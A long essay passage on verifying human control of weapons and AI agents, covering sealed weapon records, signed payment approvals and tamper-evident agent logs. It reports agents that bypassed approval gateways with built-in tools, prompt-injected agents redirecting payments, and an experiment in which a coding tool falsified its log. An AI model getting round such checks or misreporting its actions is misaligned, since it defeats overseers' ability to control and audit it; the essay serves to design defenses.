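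The proposal sets rules for the decision as well as for the record. The operator would have to take an unmistakable action to start the attack, and a separate one to select the target if there was any doubt about which target was meant. The commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Taken literally, the ban on preprocessing is too strict. Every digital camera preprocesses its data, and Horowitz and Scharre's fighter pilot, who fires at an aircraft she can see only on her instruments, would break the rule. But the sealed slice would make even a less strict rule easier to enforce, because a reviewer could see what was on the screen and how long Ruiz had to look at it.

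Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body, but a state that plans to cheat will omit some, and those weapons would leave no record. The claim that no payment escaped Lena's approval has the same gap. The scheme works better for registered weapons. The drone's box can sense a launch independently, so an attack that nobody ordered would show up as a launch without an identifier.

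To find hidden weapons, the treaty body would need information from outside the scheme. Altmann suggests that states exchange photographs and sizes of their remotely controlled weapons, allow inspections of their bases, and admit observers to their maneuvers. He also suggests that investigators collect witness reports and search the internet. The 2013 paper argues that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. This is plausible for a swarm designed to attack warships, but less so for a small drone whose remotely controlled version is already in mass production, since the state could test it openly and call it remotely controlled.

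The scheme is least suited to the most common weapons. A loitering munition destroys itself and its glass box when it hits the target. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the data but loses the independent second record, because both hashes now come from equipment in the same room. It also fails if the enemy jams the radio link in the final seconds, when a state can most easily justify letting the drone complete the attack without human control. Altmann says the rules for these weapons still have to be worked out. They matter because Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones and lose them in huge numbers.

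### The dispute over "technically unverifiable"

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, was more pessimistic. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It expected that binding limits would probably require effective verification, and it still wanted the Defense and Energy Departments to develop technology that could reassure other countries without revealing sensitive operational details.

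Altmann quotes the verdict and agrees that nobody can confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously. But he argues that, with sealed records, a treaty body can check "with an adequate degree of certainty" after the fact whether humans controlled the attacks.

The two positions conflict less than the headline of Altmann's article suggests. The commission was writing about AI-enabled weapons in general, while his scheme covers only attacks by remotely operated ones. The commission's word "currently" was also fair, since no working system existed. Altmann says the concept needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat. Until that work is done, "adequate" describes his untested expectation. That expectation looks reasonable for registered drones that carry their own glass box and return, but much less so for secret or self-destroying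 ones.

A better scheme might not have changed the commission's mind about a ban. It believed that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and would bring military and even humanitarian benefits. Altmann observes that opponents of arms control have sometimes used "it can't be verified" as a pretext. He adds that verification matters especially in the United States, where the Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. Verification was a major issue in the debate over the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the Senate rejected in 1999. The National Academies then published a report on the technical questions in 2002 and a fuller one in 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

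States can also respect a rule that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly observe the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on blinding lasers, though neither ban has compliance measures. The commission likewise thought that promises to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans could be stabilizing even though nobody could verify them. But a state loses little by giving up dumdum bullets, while an army whose drones wait for a human order could lose a battle to one whose drones don't, so each side has more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating.

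### Examining the wreckage

The sealed records come from the state under suspicion. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) also proposes checking weapons after their use, but with evidence that the state hasn't chosen to hand over. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, suggests that investigators collect downed drones and take them apart. The drones may contain flight logs, images and video. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands very probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn considers the absence of a specialized AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but the presence of one proves little, because the drone may use it only to steer toward a target that a person has picked.

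He is probably too confident about the missing chip. A crude weapon that fires at anything warm or moving could run on an ordinary processor, and it would be among the most dangerous to civilians. He also writes that a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that find and shoot at targets by themselves.

Kallenborn acknowledges that forensics has limits. Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators lack the reference copies of software that they often have for commercial models. Forensics also can't settle the hardest case, a drone with both a working radio and an autonomous mode. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that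 anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. An intact Kargu-2 might have confirmed that capability, but to test his denial, investigators would have needed a log of that flight or a record of a person giving the order.

Sealed records and forensics have nearly opposite strengths. An honest state can use sealed records to clear itself of a false accusation, which it can hardly do with the wreck of a drone that has both modes. Forensics works without the owner's consent, so it can catch an unregistered drone that has no radio receiver. A treaty body would want both, and could compare the data from a recovered drone with the hash that the drone's glass box should have stored.

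### Has anyone tried it?

No state is publicly known to have built or tested the scheme. Altmann thinks the main problem is political will. He expects no great technical or financial obstacle, because armed forces already make the recordings and would need to add only the glass boxes, the hashing software and a way to read out the codes. Researchers could begin with simulations, but they would need governments to take part in tests on real hardware. For those tests, he suggests following projects such as the joint work by Britain and Norway on nuclear verification.

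The record of the Geneva talks supports him. Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft report at least required traceability. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed that requirement among the parts that states must keep, but the report they adopted in September omitted it. Even the Red Cross did not ask for sealed records or outside inspectors. It wanted to add two provisions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

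Independent verification has become rare for weapons of every kind. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that states accept inspectors when they feel highly vulnerable to each other but trust each other enough to make a deal.

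States could use part of the scheme without a treaty. Altmann suggests that they begin by voluntarily sealing their records to build confidence, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A government accused of an autonomous attack could then release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash arrived. But the government could also withhold an embarrassing recording, and no treaty would oblige it to explain why.

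## Signed authorization records

In the weapons scheme, physical keys identify the operator and the commander, but either of them can lend a key to somebody else. To link a named person to a particular action, a record has to combine the person's identity with the details of what they approved in a way that nobody can separate later. Armed forces, banks and drug companies each solved part of this problem before AI agents existed.

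### Nuclear orders and the two-person rule

The strictest publicly known example comes from American nuclear forces. To launch nuclear weapons, the president identifies himself to officers in the Pentagon's command center with codes from a card. The command center then sends a short coded message to the launch crews. In an underground control center for land-based missiles, two officers take sealed codes out of a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. If the codes match, the officers turn their switches together, because the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

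The crews also work under the two-person rule. Whenever anybody has access to a nuclear weapon, at least two authorized people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. The rule limits what a lone officer can do but doesn't apply to the president, who needs nobody's agreement to give the order. The officers check that the order is authentic but don't evaluate the decision behind it.

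This system wasn't built to convince outsiders. The sender and the crew hold copies of the same secret codes, so the crew can trust a message that contains the right one. A foreign inspector couldn't trust the same message, because the government that printed both copies could print another matching pair later. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, because the people who can check a signature can't produce one.

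An office can borrow the two-person rule fairly directly. For example, one employee enters a large payment, another releases it, and neither can do both. Signatures can show that two people took part, but not whether the second person made mistakes less likely.

### Amount, payee and meaning

Banks have a more ordinary worry. If a one-time code shows only that the customer is present, a thief who intercepts it can use it to approve a payment to himself. European Union law answers this with "dynamic linking". The Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires banks to link a customer's approval of a remote electronic payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 gives the exact rule:

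- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code generated by the approval must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and to the identity of the payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen against tampering. A new Payment Services Regulation is due to replace the directive, but until it applies, banks follow the 2018 rule.

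For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. On a literal reading, an agent could move 1,000 euros from one supplier's payment to another's without invalidating the code, so the rule protects Lena less than a signed list of forty payments would. Companies may also be exempt from the rule, because a bank can skip the procedure for payees on a customer's list of trusted beneficiaries and for dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities consider at least as secure.

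Under EU law, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's own record that somebody used the customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. A bank and a business customer can agree to drop this protection.

American drug regulation addresses a different ambiguity, what a signature stands for. Under Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". These details must appear whenever the record is displayed or printed. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record by ordinary means. For signatures that don't use biometrics, it must also ensure that using someone else's signature would take at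 least two people working together.

Stating what a signature means would help when the agent pays at 10:02 and Lena signs at 10:40. "Responsibility" might be an honest label for her signature, but "approval" would not. But Part 11 doesn't require a digital signature. A user name and password can be enough, so an outsider reading the record still has to trust the company's system.

### Why a confirmation is weaker than a grant

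Lena's click in the agent's own window may have none of these protections. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that such a click does not by itself authorize anything. Their draft applies existing login and permission standards to agents. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has since taken it over. Zhao and colleagues report that the group's September 2026 version keeps the rule.

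The draft builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account in another. A separate authorization server issues each permission. When Lena's agent needs to pay the timber invoice, it sends a request to the server, which sends a notification to Lena's phone. If she approves there, the server issues a grant, and the agent receives a token that it must present to the payment system before the system will act.

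A grant is stronger than a confirmation because the agent can't issue a grant and the payment system can require one. With a confirmation, the agent's own program writes the record and decides whether to wait for the click.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with two invented emails. Company policy requires a grant that names the recipient and contains the hash of the attachment. For the first email, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved the recipient and the attachment hash, and the mail gateway delivered a matching email four seconds later. The second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains only a confirmation under Alvarez's name, and the server's complete log contains no grant for this email. Sending it broke the policy, although Alvarez may well have wanted it sent.

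They also prove that confirmations can't support a claim of human approval. Suppose that only the agent and the team that runs it recorded the approval. The records could then be exactly the same whether Alvarez approved the email or nobody did. An auditor who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong if nobody approved the email.

A grant can still be too broad. An ordinary OAuth token often covers many transactions, so a grant to "make payments" doesn't show that Lena approved this one. Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which stop working if somebody changes the amount. But a server can create one from a broader token without anyone's approval, so a token that contains the figure 4,800 doesn't show that Lena saw it. The draft's minimum list of audit fields includes the agent, the user, the tool, the requested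 action and the decision but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, not details such as the recipient. A company could therefore record every field on the list and still be unable to show who the approved payment was for.

The authorization server may also belong to the company under audit. That is fine if the company wants to check its own agent, but much less reassuring to a customer who is worried about the company.

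### Signed payment mandates

The FIDO Alliance is an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, writes that today's payment infrastructure is built on the assumption that a human is present at checkout, and that it offers limited support for verifiable evidence of what the user intended. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to address this problem and has donated it to the alliance.

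AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the click with signed "mandates". When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The seller signs the checkout, which contains the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both contain the hash of the seller's signed checkout, which ties them together.
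3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the mandates to the user, obtains the user's consent and signs them. This screen must run on ordinary, predictable code, with no language model involved.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
5. The seller compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed, and the payment processor checks that the token fits the purchase.
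6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

The signature proves different things depending on who holds the key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes one arrangement in which the wallet signs with a key tied to a credential that an outside issuer gave the user. In another, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent on its own screen, then signs with its own key. An auditor then has only the provider's claim that the user agreed, though the signature makes it hard for the provider to deny later that it made the claim. A single company may also play several or all of the protocol's roles, so all the signatures in a file could come from one party.

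Rival designs differ in how much they require of the buyer. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is similar to AP2 and also aims to produce a signed record of what the user authorized. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, gives the agent a payment token limited to one seller and a maximum amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests so a shop can tell a recognized agent from an anonymous bot. The spending limit and the agent's signature help prevent fraud, but neither is a signed statement by the buyer.

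### Receipts and verified messages

Other designs cover any action an agent can take. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what a system that sits between an agent and its tools must do. If an action needs a person's approval, the system holds it and gives the approver the full context. Errico recommends refusing the action if nobody answers in time.

The system then produces a signed receipt for every action, whether or not the action needed approval. The receipt contains:

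- the tool, the operation and its parameters, such as the amount and the account;
- the session and what had happened in it before the decision;
- the identities and privileges of the user, the service account and the agent;
- the decision, the policy that led to it and the reason;
- the approver's identity, decision and time, if somebody had to approve;
- the result, including any error.

Of the designs discussed here, this one has the fullest list, and anyone with the public key can check the signature offline. But the signing key belongs to the control system, not the approver. If an administrator can enter an approval in Marek's name, its receipt will be as valid as the receipt for a real approval.

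*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) starts from the person's message instead. Each message Marek sends to his agent carries a code computed from his user name, the session, the hash of the message, a single-use random number, and the time. A gateway on a separate machine verifies the code. To use a tool, the agent must cite Marek's latest verified message, and the gateway checks whether Marek's permissions allow the action. An email from a stranger posing as the agent's owner gives the agent no new authority.

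Kodathala tested 15 language models against eight attacks based on real incidents. Without the gateway, the fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and with it no attack succeeded. In a simulated bank, the gateway blocked all seven actions that attackers had steered the agents into. It also blocked one legitimate payment, to someone the user had never paid before.

This link between message and action is looser than dynamic linking, because the code covers Marek's message and not the payment. If he writes "deal with today's invoices", then for a limited time that message can authorize any transfer his permissions allow. An instruction hidden in one of those invoices would also run under Marek's authority, as Kodathala acknowledges. The code is also not a digital signature, because Marek and the gateway share the secret key. Whoever runs the gateway could therefore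 produce messages in his name, much as a government could print new nuclear codes.

### A payment of 240,000 euros to a new supplier

Suppose Marek's firm is buying an industrial saw from Brandt Saws, a company it has never paid. The agent has prepared a transfer of 240,000 euros, and under the firm's policy only Marek may approve it. A payment gateway holds the bank password, so the agent can't pay by itself. Marek reads the request on his phone, and the phone signs a record that combines the best parts of the designs above:

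| Signed field | Value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Marek, with the number of his key | Anyone with the login could have approved |
| Meaning | "I approve this payment" | Marek could say he had only seen the invoice |
| Amount | 24,000,000 euro cents | The agent could change the price |
| Payee | Brandt Saws, full account number ending in 8814 | The money could go to somebody else |
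| Invoice | Hash of the file | Somebody could swap the invoice later |
| Policy | Payment policy, version 3 | An auditor couldn't tell which limits applied |
| Time | Approved at 11:20, valid until 12:20 | An old approval could resurface months later |
| One-time number | A long random number | The agent could use one approval to pay twice |

Everyone who handles the record must read the fields the same way. AP2's documentation defines a maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beneath the definition gives 100.50. One program might read this as about a hundred dollars and another as about one dollar.

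The gateway then makes its checks in this order:

1. It checks the signature with the public key that the firm registered for Marek. Until this succeeds, it has no reason to believe any other field.
2. It checks that Marek's key is still valid and that the policy lets him approve this amount.
3. It checks that the approval has not expired.
4. It compares the amount, the payee and the account number with the transfer it is about to send, and the hash with the invoice.
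5. It checks that the one-time number is unused and, in the same step, marks it as used.
6. It sends the transfer and stores the bank's receipt with the approval.

The gateway should mark the one-time number as used after making the comparison but before paying. If it did so earlier, a faulty request could use up Marek's approval. If it did so later, two identical requests arriving together could both go through.

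Now the agent reads a forged email with new bank details and tries to send the money to an account ending in 2260. If it edits the approval, the signature no longer matches and the gateway rejects the transfer at step 1. If it changes only the transfer, the gateway rejects it at step 4. The agent can get further only by asking Marek to approve a payment to 2260. He would then see a new account number for a supplier he approved ten minutes ago and have good reason to call the supplier.

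If the forged email arrives before the approval, Marek signs a record that already contains 2260. Every check succeeds, and the record is strong evidence that the firm's owner approved the payment, even though the money goes to a thief. The gateway could compare an old supplier's account with earlier payments, but if the supplier is new, somebody has to call Brandt Saws on a number that didn't come from the same email. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number, which helps unless the thief has opened an account under a similar name.

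Some designs might not catch even the later change. AP2's payment mandate records the payee's identifier, name and, optionally, website, but no account number. This makes sense for card payments, because the processor already knows where to send the seller's money. For a bank transfer, the account number would have to be in the seller's signed checkout or in an added field.

The firm could also ask Lena to sign the same fields. Her signature should confirm something specific to her, such as "I confirmed the account by phone". If both signatures mean only "approved", each signer may be relying on the other to have checked.

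### When the agent can act as its owner

A signature is little evidence of human approval if the agent can produce it. Many agents operate a web browser in which their owner is already logged in. If the owner can open the approval page in that browser, so can the agent, and when it clicks "approve", the server will issue a valid grant under the owner's name. The proofs by Zhao and colleagues do not cover this case, because they rest on the assumption that the account holder made every approval recorded under the account.

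The designs are meant to keep the key out of the agent's reach. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model any credentials. They also recommend sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, which are keys stored on a device and usually unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. AP2 requires agent providers to ensure that the agent can neither read their signing key nor use it without the trusted surface. A passkey on Marek's phone protects well against an agent on his laptop, but not against one that can also control the phone.

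The agent may not need a signature if it has another way to act. Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools still enabled, and the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every account, key, device and tool the agent can reach before reviewing the approval records.

### When the screen differs from the record

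Marek can't read a hash or check a signature in his head, so he relies on the screen. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or showed the user one action while another ran. Marek's signature would still be valid after such an attack, even though it covered an action he never saw.

A sample request in AP2's documentation shows how such a gap could arise. The agent sends the wallet two pieces of data. One describes the confirmation screen, with the seller's name, the item (a rabbit) and a price of 150 dollars, and the other contains the mandates themselves. A manipulated agent could put 150 dollars in the screen data and 1,500 in the mandate. The protocol requires the trusted surface to show the content of the mandate, so a wallet that follows this rule would build the screen from the mandate or refuse the request if the two differed, but a poorly built wallet might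 display whatever the agent sent.

An accurate screen can also leave out the reason for the payment. Another draft, the IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), lets the agent include a reference to the user's original request, which the authorization server can display during approval and keep for audit. Marek would then see "buy the saw from the trade fair" next to the payment details. Because the agent supplies the reference, the server should check it against its own copy of what Marek wrote.

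### Approval passed along a chain of agents

Suppose Marek's purchasing agent hands the payment to a finance agent run by another company. If the purchasing agent only writes "Marek has approved this", the finance agent has no evidence that he did, because a manipulated agent could write the same sentence.

In a sound chain, Marek would sign a permission that names the purchasing agent's public key and sets limits, such as one saw from Brandt Saws for at most 240,000 euros. The purchasing agent would sign a permission for the finance agent with the same limits or tighter ones. The payment gateway would receive the whole chain, verify each signature and refuse the payment if any agent had loosened a limit. The last agent could then prove its authority without anyone trusting the agents in between.

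Current designs don't go this far. AP2 supports only one link, from the user to one agent, and its specification doesn't cover transferring a mandate between shopping agents. Errico says AARM only partly addresses the threat of a manipulated agent passing tasks to other agents. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an agent can exchange a token from one company's authorization server for a token from another's, with the user's identity attached. This helps an auditor find out on whose behalf the last agent acted. But Marek's name on the fourth agent's token doesn't show that he approved what that agent did, or even knew that it existed.

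### Standing permissions

Version 0.2 of AP2 also covers purchases that the agent makes while the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate that sets conditions and names the agent's key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with that key. The seller and payment companies then check the closed mandate against the open one. The documentation gives the example of two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000.

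The open mandate can restrict the sellers, the goods, the amount of each payment, the total budget, the dates and the number of repetitions. A program must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as unmet. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. It also forbids presenting an open mandate again until the agent has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, so that a manipulated agent can't buy the tickets from three sellers at once.

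As with Lena's standing permissions, the narrower the mandate, the more the user decides. A mandate to spend up to 500,000 euros on "business supplies" this year is technically just as valid as the one for two concert tickets. Every payment under it would have an unbroken chain of signatures back to Marek, even though he had not decided on any of them.

A firm that says "a person approves every large payment" should state how many of those payments a person signed individually and how many the agent signed under a standing permission. The two are easy to tell apart in AP2 because the user's side signs the closed mandate in a direct purchase, while the agent signs it with its own key in an autonomous one. For autonomous purchases, the auditor should also read the open mandates to check how much they left for the agent to decide.

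## Action logs and the problem of missing entries

A signed approval is evidence about one payment. If Lena's agent made 26 large transfers in March and the firm hands over 25 approvals with 25 matching transfers, every file the auditor receives is in order, but the files omit one transfer. To find it, the auditor needs a list of everything the agent did, which an action log is supposed to provide.

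An action log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the agent's software wrote them, and completeness if it includes every relevant event. Cryptography protects integrity very well but does almost nothing for completeness, so a log can accurately be called "tamper-proof" even if the software never recorded an important payment.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The toy hash from the first section, which multiplies each digit by its place and adds the results, shows how this works. Suppose the log records only amounts, and the program computes each hash from the previous hash followed by the new amount. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses 00 as the previous hash.

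| Entry | Previous code | Amount | Calculation | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 4800 | 0×1 + 0×2 + 4×3 + 8×4 + 0×5 + 0×6 | 44 |
| 2 | 44 | 1250 | 4×1 + 4×2 + 1×3 + 2×4 + 5×5 + 0×6 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 | 2300 | 4×1 + 8×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 0×5 + 0×6 | 38 |

If somebody changes the first amount to 8400, its code becomes 40, but entry 2 still contains 44. A forger who controls the whole file can fix this mismatch by recalculating all the codes, which gives 40, 40 and 22. The new chain is consistent, so the auditor will notice the change only if she recorded the old final code, 38, somewhere the forger can't reach. A code stored this way is called a checkpoint, and it protects every entry up to the point where it was recorded.

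Signatures on the entries only stop forgers who lack the key. The program that writes the log usually holds the key, so whoever controls that program can rewrite the chain of entries and sign it again.

Now suppose the agent pays the 1,250 euros but the program never writes an entry for it. The log has two entries, with the codes 44 and 30. The chain is correct, any signatures are valid, and the auditor deposits 30 as her checkpoint. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the program numbers only what it writes, and the payment of 2,300 euros becomes number 2.

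### Five states of evidence about an emailing agent

The two emails sent under Alvarez's name come from a longer teaching case by Zhao and colleagues. In it, a firm's agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails them, and the firm says that a person approves every external email. In the auditable version of this claim, each email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 needs a grant.

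The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries. The case then covers what an auditor could conclude from each of five sets of evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any address | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree about one email, including a grant issued before delivery | This email followed the policy, but the claim depends on the others too |
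| C | An email to a press address with a confirmation in the agent's log and no grant in the server's complete log | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email whose log entry names no grant, from an hour for which the firm lost the server's log | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

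A company that answers a customer's question with a screenshot of its approval setting has provided the evidence of state A. The setting shows that the agent could have asked for approval, but not what the agent sent.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy. A field in the gateway's log identifying the program that sent each email could show whether the agent sent it. The agent's signatures were valid throughout, so they didn't help reveal the missing entry.

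In state D, the missing grant may have existed, as when Lena's approval service lost a week of data. The remedy is ordinary, as in state E. If the agent attached the same reference number to each email and the corresponding request for a grant, the auditor could match the surviving records much more easily.

Zhao and colleagues invented all of these records and have not tested their method on a real agent. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in complete sets of records, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing a shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

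### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

Perhaps a very careful auditor could still learn from the agent's log alone that nothing is missing. Zhao and colleagues prove that she can't, with the same kind of argument that they use against confirmations. With Lena's payments, it goes like this:

1. Imagine a March in which the agent makes 25 large payments, each with a grant, and logs all 25. The claim that every large payment had a grant is true.
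2. Imagine another March in which the agent makes the same 25 payments and a 26th without a grant, which its software doesn't log. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is the same in both cases.
4. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both cases.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
6. A rule that is never wrong must therefore answer "undecidable".

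Adding hashes, signatures or checkpoints to the log does not reveal the missing entry, because the software computes them from the same 25 entries in both Marches. An auditor can detect the omission from the bank statement, which has 25 lines in one March and 26 in the other.

If the log of grants is complete, one payment without a grant disproves the claim that a human approved every payment in March, whatever else happened that month, but finding 25 payments that each have a grant doesn't prove it.

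The agent's own log is therefore still worth reading. It can't clear the firm, but an entry for an unapproved payment is like an admission. That admission is reliable if, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the audited party may leave actions out but never invents one. They also assume that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through them. In practice, software can log actions that never happened, and a bug could make a bank's records inaccurate.

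A rule that is "never wrong" is also a demanding standard. Auditors of company accounts accept a small risk of error, and if this program logged its actions correctly in a thousand tests, an auditor could fairly argue that it probably left no accidental gaps in March. But the tests are poor evidence about an agent manipulated by a forged invoice, or a firm that wants to hide something, because they included neither.

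### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program through which a language model edits code, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a report, which the model never wrote, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

The researchers also kept a ledger that aider didn't control, which recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared the log with this ledger to find events missing from the log and invented entries that had no match in the ledger. The comparison exposed all 28 falsifications.

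This was an easy test, because they had planted the falsehoods themselves. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before the records existed, ran three programs with another company's model, and then altered the resulting logs. The ledger exposed 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs.

In an earlier round with five log formats, it caught 109 of 115, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless difference in what the two records contained, and the number fell to one after the researchers exempted such differences. A firm that compares its agent's log with a bank statement should expect similar false alarms at first from fees, currencies and time zones.

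Reading the log more carefully did not reliably reveal missing entries. The researchers asked two AI models whether logs were faithful accounts of the run. One model called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest logs. People also missed many alterations in a related test, where each altered log contained one careful change. By majority vote, twenty volunteers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones.

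Entries also go missing from logs when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the program rejected the reply, prompted the model to send one request, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, requests were missing from its logs in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected requests never ran, so the logs aren't missing any actions. But if a payment agent had tried to make three transfers at once, Marek would probably want to know about the attempt.

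Dai and colleagues examined 16 programs for building and running agents and found none with a record that an outsider can check without trusting the program. Three kept a log that accepts only additions, but the program itself writes it. The other 13 kept no such log.

Another of their tests shows where an outside record should be kept. In 14 runs, they changed any failing result of a software test into a pass before it reached either the model or the log. The ledger of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result as the log. But the ledger of processes had stored the exit code, a number with which a program reports success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. Similarly, a perfect transcript of everything Lena's agent sent to its model can't replace the bank's record of where the money went.

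The study covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes and didn't involve human approval, so its detection rates don't carry over to payments. The people who ran the programs also ran the ledger. They could check part of it against the model company's own copies, and all 708 stored exchanges matched exactly, but those copies cover only the messages, not what happened on the computer.

### A gateway that every action must pass

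Zhao and colleagues recommend guidance under which each company would name a party other than the agent to record every kind of consequential action, and would routinely compare that record with the agent's own. A gateway between the agent and the outside world could do the recording.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a typical design. Every tool request passes through a wrapper that hashes the input and the result, and a separate component signs the hashes and the time to produce a receipt. Investigators could reconstruct the agent's exact sequence of actions from these receipts in about 85% of 150 test episodes. Gupta's claim that an agent can't act undetected rests on every valid tool call going through the wrapper, so it holds only for those calls. In Kodathala's tests, models with access to other tools bypassed the gateway.

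To close such routes, Dai and colleagues did all 84 runs of their harder test in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it. Marek's firm could get a similar effect by asking the bank to accept transfers only from the firm's gateway, which already holds the bank password.

The gateway can lose entries too. If it sends a payment first and writes the entry afterward, a crash between the two steps leaves a payment with no record. It should write the entry before sending the payment and add the bank's response when it arrives. A crash then leaves an entry with no response, and somebody can look up what happened to the payment.

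A gateway run by the firm's IT department, like the firm's own authorization server, helps Marek check his agent but does little for a customer who distrusts Marek. The customer needs a record from a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

### Receipts from the service that acts

The bank is such a party. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes to make every service an agent uses into a similar witness, with a protocol called Sello. It works in these steps:

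1. The agent shows the service an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so nobody can substitute another key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the result, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or was denied.
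4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, so that only the owner can read it.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and publishes it in a public log that accepts only additions. Independent witnesses sign the state of the log, which prevents the log's operator from quietly rewriting it.
6. The owner searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

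The agent and its operator can't forge a receipt, because they don't have the service's key. Outsiders can't read the receipts, but they can see which service signed each one and a reference computed from the token. So they could count how often somebody's agent used a certain service without learning whose agent it was.

The public log also adds its own time to each receipt. A thief who steals a service's key can put a false time in a receipt, but he can't falsify the time the log adds. Once the service revokes the key, owners reject any receipt signed with it that the log receives afterward. Forged receipts that reach the log before the revocation still pass.

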